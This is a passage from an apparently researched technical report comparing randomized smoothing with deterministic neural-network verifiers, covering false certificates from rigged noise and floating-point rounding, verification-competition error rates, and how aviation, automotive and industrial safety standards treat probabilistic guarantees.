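| All values made positive | 18% | 81 times |
| Only some negative values made positive | 5% | 18 times |
| Values pulled towards zero | 16% | 41 times |
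| Values pushed away from zero | 2% | 2.1 times |

The 81-fold increase is less serious than it sounds, because no radius can exceed about 0.80 at these settings, so the original radius must have been 0.01 or less. The larger radius may also still be correct, since the genuine one is only a lower limit. To judge the danger, Dahiya and colleagues use earlier attacks on ImageNet by Cohen and colleagues, which succeeded 17% of the time at 1.5 times the certified radius and 53% of the time at twice the radius.

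α offers no protection here. The certifier correctly estimates how often the candidate class wins under the noise it was given, but the theorem needs the probability under Gaussian noise. More samples only make the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise.

Dahiya and colleagues report that NIST's standard tests for random bits, at their default settings, did not detect the attacks. The drop in accuracy could be a warning sign. When they replaced the Gaussian noise directly with its positive half, correct predictions fell from 374 to 314 out of 500. But they expect many users to overlook a moderate drop, because noise normally reduces accuracy.

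The attack requires access to the certifier's software or to the cloud service that runs it. The US National Security Agency set a precedent in cryptography when it promoted a random-number generator that had a hidden weakness and became the default in a commercial security library. Even without sabotage, many generators for scientific computing are designed for speed rather than unpredictability. The one in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, is based on a cipher that its designers weakened to make it faster.

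Voráček and Hein recommend a cryptographically secure random number generator, whose output no practical test can distinguish from true randomness. If the assessor runs one with a secret seed, the bound α holds again for practical purposes.

### Deterministic verifiers with false certificates

Jin and colleagues also tested two deterministic verifiers on networks that classify handwritten digits. For each image, they found an adversarial example, measured its distance from the original, and checked whether the verifier would certify the image up to exactly that distance. A sound verifier should never do this. One verifier was β-CROWN, part of the tool that later won the verification competition. The other used mixed-integer programming, an exact method that searches through the on and off cases of the ReLUs.

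| Verifier and network | Images with an adversarial example | Wrongly certified |
|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN, one hidden neuron | 2,078 | 53 (2.6%) |
| Mixed-integer programming, 100 hidden neurons with positive weights | 8,406 | 5,108 (60.8%) |
| Mixed-integer programming, 100 hidden neurons with ordinary training | 9,671 | 1,531 (15.8%) |

These percentages are much higher than the error rate would be in ordinary use. Every question was at the exact distance where the answer changes, so a tiny rounding error was enough to reverse it. The experimenters also measured the distances with ordinary floating-point software, so some of the violations may come from errors in that measurement.

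Other researchers had already found false certificates of this kind. Jin and colleagues report that Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, created new inputs by adjusting the brightness of test images, then found adversarial examples within the distances a verifier had certified for those inputs. Zombori and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, used specially designed networks.

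A specially designed network can be much more dangerous than a borderline input, because the error can be large. Suppose a network computes 10¹⁷ + s − 10¹⁷, where s changes from 0 to 1 when a certain mark appears in the image. A verifier that works from left to right always gets 0 and concludes that the mark has no effect. If the deployed software subtracts the two large numbers first, it gets 1 whenever the mark is present, and later layers can use that difference to change the network's answer.

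### Outward rounding and the deployed network

The usual fix is outward rounding. The verifier represents each quantity by an interval, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up, so the interval is certain to contain the exact result. With 16 digits, for example, one third becomes an interval from 0.3333333333333333 to 0.3333333333333334. When Jin and colleagues applied this to random linear classifiers, their attack's success rate fell to zero. They did not test it on neural networks, but Voráček and Hein note that verifiers often use the same idea.

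Outward rounding guarantees that a verifier's bounds hold for a network computed in exact arithmetic, but not necessarily for the deployed network, which also rounds. For example, a verifier that computes 10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷ + 1 with outward rounding correctly gets an interval containing only 1. A deployed program that computes 10¹⁷ + 1 − 10¹⁷ gets 0, which is outside that interval, because it rounds 10¹⁷ + 1 to 10¹⁷.

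Differences like this can arise whenever the deployed network uses another number format, library or processor. Jin and colleagues cite research showing that results from verifiers designed for floating-point networks may not hold for quantized networks, which store numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. For a certificate to cover the deployed network, either the verifier has to allow for every rounding error and order of operations that could occur there, or the developer has to fix these details in advance and verify that exact version.

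Few tools are described as sound for floating-point arithmetic. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, say it is sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors. They don't make that claim for graphics cards, which the tool also uses to handle large networks.

### Wrong answers in the verification competition

The annual competition for neural network verifiers provides the broadest evidence of how often their answers are wrong. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. For each problem, a tool must either prove that a property holds or produce a counterexample.

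| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | none listed |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | none listed |
| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | none listed |
| Bright | 1,026 | 1,022 | none listed |
| CORA | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| ACT | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 |
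| n2v | 632 | 1,045 | none listed |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 955 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 |

The last column counts missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's developer attributes the tool's invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that prepared them for submission. For safety, an invalid counterexample is much less serious than a false proof, because it raises a false alarm instead of hiding a real danger.

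Some false proofs may also be missing from the table, since the correct answer to most problems is unknown. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. A false proof therefore goes unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample.

On one set of 21 problems about networks that generate images, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 8 properties and found 12 counterexamples, leaving one problem unsolved. SobolBox only samples points and cannot prove anything, yet it received credit for 9 proofs and 10 counterexamples. It received penalties for its other two answers, probably because it wrongly reported those properties as true. Its ninth proof was probably for the problem that neither of the leading tools could solve, and that answer counted as correct because nobody had refuted it.

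The scoring discourages careless answers, but not strongly enough for safety-critical work. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so guessing gains points on average if the chance of being wrong is below 1 in 16. The organisers tightened the checks in 2026. They had previously accepted counterexamples that violated the problem's limits very slightly, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. A counterexample must now satisfy every condition exactly to disprove another tool's result.

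Some problems are designed to expose unsound verifiers. One set encodes 100 logic puzzles as neural networks, half with a solution and half without, so the right answers are known in advance. Another, SoundnessBench, follows an idea from Zhou and colleagues (2024) and includes problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples that are hard for standard attacks to find. A verifier that reports a proof for one of these problems must be wrong, even if no other tool can find the counterexample.

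Ordinary problem sets can fail to reveal such errors. The developers of the vision transformer problems removed nearly all images for which a strong attack found an adversarial example. Kaulen and colleagues include the developers' warning that this set may not reveal unsound verifiers, because few remaining images have a known violation.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also write out a proof for a separate program to check. The checker can be much simpler than the verifier because it does not have to find the proof. An error in the verifier leads to a rejected proof instead of a false certificate, provided the checker is correct.

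Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b, where a is at least 0.4 and b is at most 0.3, and a violation would require a result of zero or less. The proof consists of two multipliers, 2 for the limit on a and 1 for the limit on b. The checker uses them to combine the limits and finds that 2a − b is at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so no violation is possible. It can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors.

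For a whole network, the proof lists the cases from branch and bound and gives multipliers for each one. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and that each leads to a contradiction. These proofs can be very long when there are many cases. They also apply to the network in exact arithmetic, so the deployed software may still behave differently.

Several groups, including NeuralSAT's developers, have published methods for producing such proofs. The competition does not yet require them, but Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Proofs would be especially useful for tools like Vibecheck, which came second in 2026. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. An assessor with a trustworthy checker would not need to examine the AI-written code that found the proof.

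### Comparing the chances of error

With sound arithmetic and a secure random number generator, the probability that sampling error makes a smoothing certificate wrong is at most a known value, α. If α is 10⁻⁹, almost all the remaining doubt is about bugs, hardware and whether the deployed classifier matches the certified one. A deterministic certificate has no sampling error, but it is open to the same doubts, and its developer normally gives no figure for them. Choosing between the two therefore means deciding whether to accept a small, known risk of error on top of an unknown one.

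The competition results cannot supply the missing figure. α,β-CROWN had one faulty result alongside 3,164 correct ones, or about 0.03%, which is below the 0.1% usually allowed in smoothing papers. But this rate counts only detected errors, and the problems were not a random sample of real safety questions. Even if all 1,947 of Vibecheck's proofs were known to be correct and the problems were representative, the zero-failure bound would show, with 99.9% confidence, only that Vibecheck's rate of false proofs was below about 0.35%.

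The attacks do not show how often certificates fail in ordinary use, because researchers chose borderline distances, built special classifiers or altered the random numbers to cause failures. For honestly trained networks, the close agreement between standard and sound smoothing suggests that rounding rarely matters, although a few false certificates could exist without changing the averages much. An assessor who has to consider a dishonest developer cannot rely on that agreement, because a network can be deliberately built to receive a false certificate on every test image.

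## What verification researchers and smoothing proponents argue

Some researchers who build deterministic certifiers reject smoothing because a smoothing certificate can be false. Smoothing's proponents reply that the chance of this can be made as small as anyone likes, and that deterministic methods only work on weaker networks. But most objections to smoothing concern the computation it requires, the classifier it certifies and the perturbations it covers, and these would remain even if the chance of error were zero.

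### Whether any chance of error is acceptable

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) argue in *LipNeXt* that even a false-positive rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical applications, "where certification guarantees must be absolute". They accept that α can be made smaller, but object that this requires significantly more noisy images, and smoothing already needs thousands or tens of thousands of runs per image.

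Cohen and colleagues had already pointed out in 2019 that their algorithms can succeed with arbitrarily high probability. Hu and colleagues also overestimate how much sampling this requires, because the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. A certifier can even lower α without drawing more samples. With 1,950 noisy copies of an image and σ = 0.5, a certified radius of 0.14 requires about 64% of the copies to agree at α = 0.001, and about 68% at α = 10⁻⁹. Only images with agreement between these two figures lose their certificates at that radius.

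Hu and colleagues' alternative, LipNeXt, is a network whose output never changes by more than its input does. A large enough gap between the top two scores therefore guarantees that the label stays the same within a known radius, and a single run gives both the label and the radius. Each layer mostly multiplies its input by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the input without stretching it.

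On a real computer, this guarantee isn't absolute either. The training method uses approximations that leave the matrices slightly non-orthogonal. Hu and colleagues correct this after every pass through the training data, but rounding still leaves small errors. If each of the network's 32 blocks stretched distances by one part in a thousand, the true radius could be about 3% smaller than the stated one. An engineer could measure the stretching and allow for it, but a very small risk would remain.

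### A near-certain statement about a better network

Cohen and colleagues argue for smoothing mainly on the grounds that it assumes nothing about the network. They compared it with a deterministic method by Wong and colleagues (2018), which trains a network to be easy to verify. Even when both methods used the same small architecture, smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii. Cohen and colleagues argue that this is because Wong's training drives many of the weights to zero, while smoothing leaves the base classifier free to use its full capacity.

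In 2019, no deterministic method worked on ImageNet. LipNeXt now works there with models of up to two billion parameters, but it still certifies fewer images than smoothing.

| ImageNet classifier | Guarantee | ℓ2 radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt (Hu and colleagues) | Deterministic | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Smoothed ResNet-50 (Zargarbashi and colleagues) | High-probability | 0.14 | 60.0% | 56.1% |
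| LipNeXt (Hu and colleagues) | Deterministic | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Smoothed ResNet-50 (Cohen and colleagues) | High-probability | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |

The comparison is rough because the networks differ and the smoothing results come from samples of 2,048 and 500 test images. Still, at both radii, an engineer who chose LipNeXt to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of a false certificate would give up a correct, certified answer on about 15 of every 100 images. That seems a bad trade for most vision systems if computing time is no obstacle.

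Participants in the workshop behind *Science of Safe AI* also worried that overestimating the worst case could make a system too cautious and therefore less safe. For example, a car that brakes whenever it cannot prove the road is clear might cause rear-end collisions.

This argument for smoothing is much weaker for small networks. Deterministic verifiers can handle a collision-avoidance network with five inputs, so smoothing it would add noise and sampling for little benefit. The gap on large networks may also narrow. At radius 1.0, the best earlier certified accuracy that Hu and colleagues list for a network of this type was 14.2%, while LipNeXt reached 21.1% with one billion parameters and 22.4% with two billion.

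### Sampling at every prediction

Cohen and colleagues concede that smoothing has one major drawback. Nobody can compute a smoothed neural network's answer exactly, so the deployed system has to sample even when it needs only a label. PREDICT took 0.15 seconds per prediction on their hardware with 100 noisy copies of the input, which is too slow for a camera that takes ten frames a second.

Cullen and colleagues point out that the runs are independent, so a system can divide them among many processors. This shortens the delay but does not reduce the total computation, and a small drone may have no room or power for the extra processors.

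Cohen and colleagues suggest guarding against attackers who force the system to abstain by certifying a smaller radius, within which the leading class keeps a clear margin. In the earlier example, with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 1.16. Within a distance of 0.74, at least 80% of noisy copies still receive the original label. With 100 copies and α = 0.001, PREDICT would then abstain less than once in a thousand queries. With 1,000 copies, the abstention rate stays below that level up to a distance of about 1.03. An engineer can therefore make forced abstentions rare by accepting a smaller radius or using more computation.

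### Fitting a certificate into a larger proof

*Science of Safe AI* describes probabilistic guarantees as more feasible for complex systems than worst-case ones, but difficult to integrate with the verification of traditional software. A traditional proof combines statements that hold without exception. For an automatic braking system, it might go as follows:

1. The network recognises the pedestrian despite any sensor error up to a stated size.
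2. Whenever the network reports a pedestrian, the control software applies the brakes within a tenth of a second.
3. If the brakes engage by then, the car stops in time.

If the first statement is only very probable, the conclusion is too, and a tool that requires each premise to be either true or false cannot use it.

For smoothing, handling this problem mostly means keeping track of the α values. The chance that sampling makes the conclusion wrong is at most the sum of these values over all the certificates and sampled labels the conclusion relies on.

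Much of the argument can also stay deterministic. Cohen and colleagues cite a later theorem showing that moving an image by a distance d changes Φ⁻¹(p) by at most d/σ. This bound holds with certainty for every image, so a system proof could use it as an ordinary premise and treat each estimate of p as a measurement with a known error, like a sensor reading.

Guarantees about the violation fraction are harder to combine because they depend on the distribution of inputs. If the car brakes earlier, its camera records different scenes, and the old estimate may no longer apply. According to the workshop report, these methods work poorly under such shifts.

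A smoothing certificate would also be limited in scope even if it held with certainty, because it only shows that one label stays the same around one input. A deterministic verifier can prove a rule for a whole range of situations, for example that a collision-avoidance network never reports "clear" when another aircraft is close and straight ahead.

For images, deterministic verifiers often lack this advantage too, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) notes that engineers can sometimes define safety for a whole vehicle even when they cannot define correctness for its object detector. It cites methods that use the requirements on the whole system to derive what each component must guarantee.

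### Smoothing without sampling

*Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) presents a version of smoothing for the ℓ1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. This version has no sampling error, so it shows which objections to smoothing depend on α.

Their method blurs the image by splitting the range of pixel values instead of adding noise. Each pixel value lies between 0 and 1 and gets a random threshold between 0 and some number T. In the simplest case, where T is at least 1, there are two possibilities:

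- If the threshold is below 1, it splits the range in two, and the method replaces the pixel value with the midpoint of the part that contains it.
- If the threshold is 1 or more, the method replaces the value with 0.5, which removes all information about it.

If an attacker changes a pixel from 0.3 to 0.4, the blurred pixel changes only if its threshold falls between these values, which has probability 0.1/T. By the union bound, the probability that any pixel of the blurred image changes is at most the attacker's total change divided by T. No class's share of the votes can change by more than this, so the label cannot change if the attacker's total change is less than T/2 times the gap between the top two shares.

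The union bound doesn't require the thresholds to be independent, so a single random number can set all of them, with a fixed offset for each pixel. Because image files store only 256 levels per value, only 255 × T settings of this number matter. The certifier runs the network once for each setting and gets the exact vote, so α is zero.

Ordinary added noise doesn't allow this shortcut. Suppose two pixels always receive the same noise, and a classifier checks whether the first is more than 0.4 brighter than the second. The noise cancels out, so changing the pixels from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4 switches the vote from unanimous for one class to unanimous for the other, although the total change is only 0.4.

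On CIFAR-10, at the highest noise level tested, the deterministic method took 0.41 seconds per image, while the best earlier randomized method took 13.44 seconds with 100,000 samples. At an ℓ1 radius of 4, the deterministic method certified 36% of images correctly, and the randomized method certified 27%. Some of the improvement came from removing estimation error, and some from a kind of blurring that networks handle better than heavy noise.

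| | Randomized smoothing | Levine and Feizi's method | LipNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false certificate from sampling | Up to α | None | None |
| Abstains when the vote is close | Yes | No | No |
| Runs for a label | Typically 100 or more | 132 to 3,091 | 1 |
| Runs for a certificate | Typically 2,000 to 100,000 | No extra runs | No extra runs |
| Network design | Any | Any | Special layers only |
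| Perturbation measure | ℓ2, with Gaussian noise | ℓ1 | ℓ2 |
| Can certify a wrong label | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Setting α to zero removes the false certificates and the abstentions, and gives a system proof a premise that is certain to be true. But the certificate still covers only the smoothed classifier, which is less accurate on clean images than an ordinary network. It can also increase the amount of computation, which is already an objection to smoothing. At high noise levels, a deterministic system that needs only a label has to run the network about 3,000 times, while a randomized system can often do so with 100 runs.

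The deterministic version also covers fewer kinds of attack. Levine and Feizi left open the question of extending it to other distances. They mention a deterministic method for ℓ2, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and its developers thought it unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

Deterministic smoothing works well against an attacker who covers part of an image, for example with a sticker on a road sign. The network classifies many small pieces of the image separately and outputs the most common answer. A sticker of a given size can touch only a known number of pieces, so if the most common answer leads by enough, the sticker provably cannot change the result.

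### Objections to certificates of both kinds

Cullen and colleagues argue in a 2025 position paper that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, and that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". None of their main objections depends on α.

An attacker may not respect the distance measure in the certificate. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by one step out of 255 would be invisible but has an ℓ2 length of 1.52. A certificate with a radius of 1.0 doesn't cover that change, whether the certificate is deterministic or probabilistic. Rotating the image slightly can also move it far outside the radius.

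Cullen and colleagues also argue that certificates can help an attacker. A certified radius shows where no adversarial examples exist, so the attacker can search elsewhere. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

Their central objection is that a certificate doesn't show whether an image has already been attacked, since altered images can receive certificates too. This is true, but a certificate can still protect the system if it covers the largest change the attacker can make. Suppose the attacker can move an image by at most 0.5, and the system accepts only images with a certified radius above 0.5. The original image then lies inside the altered image's certified region, so the network must give both the same label. The attack therefore hasn't changed the label, though it may have been wrong already. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe this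 as the standard way to use a certificate.

This defence requires a certificate for every image the deployed system receives. Certificates for a test set, including deterministic ones, cover only inputs near the test images. LipNeXt can certify each new image in a single run, while smoothing needs thousands. For a system that has to certify live images, the extra computation is therefore a stronger argument against smoothing than the chance of error.

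Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) respond to the heavy computation smoothing requires with a quick check that gives up some certainty. Hu and colleagues (2026) draw the opposite conclusion from the same problem, and their position is easier to defend when an attacker can choose the inputs.

Cullen and colleagues accept that even an incomplete guarantee improves security, but worry that people who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other protections. They also want researchers to report memory use, running time and the scope for parallel computation, so that users can compare methods. The annual verification competition does some of this, but they note that it leaves out randomized smoothing and networks like LipNeXt.

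### What probability would be enough

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that safety-critical AI systems should come with quantitative guarantees, which need not be certain. They grade verification methods from 0 to 10 and regard levels 8 to 10 as strong. Level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and a formal proof is the special case in which that bound is zero. One of the 17 authors, Clark Barrett, helped develop Reluplex, an early deterministic verifier for neural networks, so this view has support among verification researchers.

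Level 9 requires a bound on the probability that the whole system violates its safety requirements, according to a mathematical model of its surroundings. α covers only one possible cause of failure, so a small α does not by itself put a system at level 9.

The model of the surroundings may also be wrong, which affects deterministic proofs too. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a system that provably meets its requirements over n steps, according to a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then meets them in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. (Here ε is unrelated to the violation fraction.) At ten steps a second and ε = 10⁻⁹, the chance of failure could be as high as 3.6 in 100,000 per hour, even with a perfect proof. A fresh smoothing certificate at every step with α = 10⁻¹⁸ would add less than one in ten trillion to that hourly chance.

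Dalrymple and colleagues want the safety requirements to state how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation, but they do not say what probability of failure is low enough. Developers would have to set out the assumptions behind their figures so that regulators and the public could challenge them.

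## What safety standards ask for: failure rates and sound proofs

Aviation authorities require that a given catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems happen at most about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers apply this limit to failures whose rate they can calculate, such as those of a worn pump, but not to mistakes in software. For software, the standards require a disciplined development process, and a proof can replace some tests only if the proof method never approves a false claim. A smoothing certificate fits neither scheme well. Making α small enough to meet the aviation limit takes little computation, but it doesn't reduce the much larger risk that the smoothed classifier is wrong.

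### Where the aviation target comes from

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes how makers of large aeroplanes can show that their systems are safe. The limit it sets on the rate of a failure depends on how severe the effects would be.

| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | Usual software level |
|---|---|---|---|
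| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

The limits are orders of magnitude, so a calculated 3 × 10⁻⁹ can still pass as catastrophic-grade. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same figures. In EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, a collection of rules and guidance for large aeroplanes, the agency derives the strictest one as follows:

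1. Historically, operational and airframe-related causes led to about one serious accident per million flight hours.
2. About 10% of these accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems. New designs should do no worse, which gives a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such failures together.
3. Nobody can check that total without analysing every system on the aircraft. The authorities therefore assumed, "arbitrarily" in EASA's own word, that an aircraft has about a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions.
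4. Dividing 10⁻⁷ equally among them gives 10⁻⁹ each.

The FAA traces this reasoning to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The British authority first set only the combined limit of 10⁻⁷ and introduced the hundred conditions when adding up every hazard proved impractical. The FAA adopted the figures in 1982 and has kept them because the in-service safety record has been acceptable.

The target therefore comes from an old accident rate and a round number. It applies to a failure condition of the whole aircraft, such as the loss of all flight controls, rather than to a single component or wrong output. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, a failure condition at the limit has about a 9% chance of occurring at least once in the fleet.

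Engineers usually reach such low figures by multiplying probabilities. If each of two independent computers fails once in 30,000 hours, both will fail on the same one-hour flight about once in a billion flights. In addition to this calculation, the FAA requires that no single failure, however improbable, can cause a catastrophe, and it treats several failures as one unless the manufacturer shows that they are independent.

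### Random failures and systematic faults

Multiplying failure probabilities works for hardware because parts wear out or break at random, at rates engineers can estimate from past use. Software does not wear out, and a programming mistake is a systematic fault, so two computers running the same program will fail together whenever conditions trigger that mistake.

The FAA's definitions reflect this difference. An error in requirements, design or implementation can cause a failure but does not itself count as one. The FAA provides its probability figures only for "statistically controllable" hazards. Engineers can find the errors in a simple device by testing it exhaustively. Exhaustive testing is impossible for complex systems, so the FAA accepts development assurance, a planned series of activities for finding and correcting errors.

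DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, grades software from level A, the most severe, to level E according to how severe a failure would be. Higher levels require more checks, and more of those checks must be done by people who did not write the software. The standard does not assign a failure probability to any level, so an engineer cannot treat level A as a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour in a calculation.

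A sampling error in smoothing can belong to either category, depending on when the certifier draws the noise. If the deployed system draws fresh noise for every prediction, its sampling errors are random, and α limits their rate. They resemble random hardware failures, with the advantage that the limit comes from a theorem instead of past failures. But if a developer certifies a set of images once, before the product goes on sale, a false certificate is a fixed mistake that every vehicle shares. α then describes a single event during development, so multiplying it by hours of operation makes no sense.

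The aviation rules on hidden failures offer a rough comparison for certificates issued in advance. When two failures together would cause a catastrophe and one of them could go unnoticed for more than one flight, EASA allows the hidden failure a probability of up to 1 in 1,000, provided that the other failure is rare enough and the combination stays within 10⁻⁹ per hour. A false certificate is also harmless until a perturbation that it wrongly ruled out occurs. With α = 0.001, that perturbation could occur up to once in a million hours within the same limit.

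This is only an analogy, because the rule concerns failures, not design errors. It also gives little support to the customary α, because both authorities expect manufacturers to eliminate hidden failures as far as is practical before relying on the allowance, and reducing α takes little extra computation.

### Cars and industrial plants

The main safety standard for electronics in cars, ISO 26262, makes the same division. It grades hazards from A to D by how severe the harm could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily people can avoid it. At level D, the target for random hardware failures that violate a safety goal is below 10⁻⁸ per hour. For systematic faults, including all software faults, the standard sets out methods of design, review and testing but no target rate.

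Most mistakes by a neural network fit neither category well. If a network that processes camera images misses a white lorry against a bright sky, no part has broken and the code may be running exactly as written. ISO 21448 covers such hazards, which come from the limits of a function that is working as designed. It requires developers to define acceptance criteria, for example that an automated car causes no more harm than a careful human driver, and to set validation targets for checking whether the car meets them. The standard does not set a universal failure rate.

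EU Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated driving systems, gives 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as an indicative criterion, based on European accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. Manufacturers may use other measures if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes such levels as specifying acceptable probabilities or rates of failure. At the highest level, a system that runs continuously may fail dangerously between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ times per hour. For a system that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, the range is 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ per demand. If each demand needed one smoothed prediction, the customary α of 0.001 would allow at least ten times as many errors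 as that level permits.

IEC 61508 also treats software differently from hardware. It recommends particular techniques for each level instead of requiring a calculated failure rate. The techniques include formal methods, which use mathematics to specify software and prove properties of it.

### When a proof can replace a test

Aviation has the most detailed rules for using such proofs. DO-333, the supplement to DO-178C on formal methods, allows formal analysis to replace some tests. The condition that matters most for smoothing is that an analysis counts as formal only if it is sound, which means that it "never asserts a property to be true when it may not be true". That wording comes from *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (Brown, Delseny and colleagues, 2010), which appeared while a joint committee was still drafting the rules. AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards*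 quotes the later wording, which ends with "when it is not true".

Formal analysis is attractive because it covers every case. Brown and colleagues point out that a finite set of tests cannot, in general, verify a requirement containing "always" or "never", and robustness within a bound is such a requirement.

Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, describe how the aircraft maker Airbus used proofs in place of some unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately. It did this for parts of the critical software on the A380, A350 and A400M. The process has three steps:

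1. An engineer writes down, in formal logic, what each function may assume about its inputs and what must be true of its outputs.
2. An engineer writes the function in the programming language C.
3. A proof tool tries to show that the code meets the requirement for every permitted input.

Airbus also has to check that the compiler, which translates the C code into machine instructions, preserves the properties the tool proved. Even with this extra work, the proofs took less effort than unit testing, largely because engineers could rerun them automatically after each change. The company still tests how the pieces work together, including their timing and their interaction with the hardware.

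Another aircraft maker, Dassault-Aviation, experimented with proofs of robustness, meaning that flight control software keeps working despite abnormal inputs. Its tools had to prove a few hundred properties. They proved about 85% by calculating the range of values each variable could take, and the rest by logical deduction. The range calculation accounted for floating-point rounding, which some neural network verifiers leave out.

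Checking the translated program is harder with a deterministic certificate than with a smoothing certificate. A deterministic certificate usually describes the network in exact arithmetic, whereas CERTIFY, which produces the smoothing certificate, can run the deployed program itself.

### Is a smoothing certificate a proof, a test or neither?

Taken literally, the definition of soundness excludes any certificate with α above zero. A sound method never declares a false property true, and CERTIFY can do so even at α = 2⁻¹²⁸. Levine and Feizi's version of smoothing could meet the definition because it counts every vote instead of sampling.

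This strictness can look odd. DO-333 requires engineers to use manual review or non-formal analysis to look for code that serves no requirement. Moy and Ledinot explain that any practical formal tool would miss some of this code and would therefore be unsound. Human reviewers also miss things, and nobody states their error rate. An engineer could fairly ask why the rules accept a reviewer who may overlook one problem in a hundred but not a calculation that errs once in 10¹⁴ runs.

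The best reason to require a sound proof is that a formal analysis can remove the need for tests, which leaves fewer later checks to catch its mistakes. A rule without a threshold is also easier to enforce, because the authority does not have to judge whether a developer calculated α correctly or drew the noise honestly. These are good reasons for caution when α is 0.001, but they are much weaker when α is 10⁻¹⁴, the assessor draws the noise, and other tests still take place.

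Like a test, CERTIFY runs the real program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs. But an ordinary test requires a specific result for each input and fails on any other. In CERTIFY, thousands of noisy copies can receive the wrong label without affecting the verdict, and the conclusion covers perturbations that nobody ran.

Structural coverage, the usual way of judging whether testing is sufficient, doesn't help here either. DO-178C uses it to measure how much of a program's code the tests have exercised. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single input can give 100% coverage of a neural network, because every input passes through all of its neurons. A developer could therefore reach full coverage by testing one noisy copy of an input, without learning anything useful about robustness.

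DO-178C also recognises non-formal analysis. Brown and colleagues describe analysis as a repeatable assessment of correctness, and smoothing can be repeatable if the assessor records the noise and the developer claims slightly less than the measured radius. But DO-178 traditionally required tests of the finished program, and DO-333 added only sound formal analysis as a substitute. A smoothing certificate can therefore support the required tests but cannot replace them under the ordinary rules.

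A developer might try to meet the rules by splitting the certificate into two parts. The smoothing theorem would be the proof, and sampling would provide evidence for the theorem's assumption about p, the share of noisy copies that receive the leading label. Moy and Ledinot note that formal analyses of ordinary software also depend on assumptions that engineers must justify, such as the range of values a sensor can produce.

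This argument's weakness is that p describes the network itself, not its surroundings. If developers could assume whatever they had measured about their own software, sampling could replace much of the proof that DO-333 requires. An authority might accept the argument for smoothing because the error in p has a proven limit, but the standard doesn't require it to.

The more realistic route is to ask for approval as an alternative method. The FAA describes its guidance as one acceptable way to comply with its rules, not the only one. Airbus took this route before DO-333 existed. Its unit proofs departed from DO-178B, the previous version of the standard, so the company worked with the certification authorities to get them accepted. But those proofs were sound, so Airbus did not have to persuade anyone to accept a stated chance of error.

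Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, set out what formal methods must provide to be "at least as good as" a conventional approach. Smoothing has a strong case by that comparison if the requirement is that no perturbation within a given distance changes the label, because an α of 10⁻¹⁴ gives much better assurance than any practical number of ordinary tests. Rushby (2007), in *Just-in-Time Certification*, proposed a form of safety case that could include this evidence. It combines unconditional formal claims with other kinds of evidence and uses probability theory to assess them together.

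### Trust in the tool

DO-333 covers whether a method is sound, but the program that carries it out may still contain bugs. A companion standard, DO-330, addresses those bugs through tool qualification. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* quotes the aim from DO-178C: a tool should give at least as much confidence as the process it replaces.

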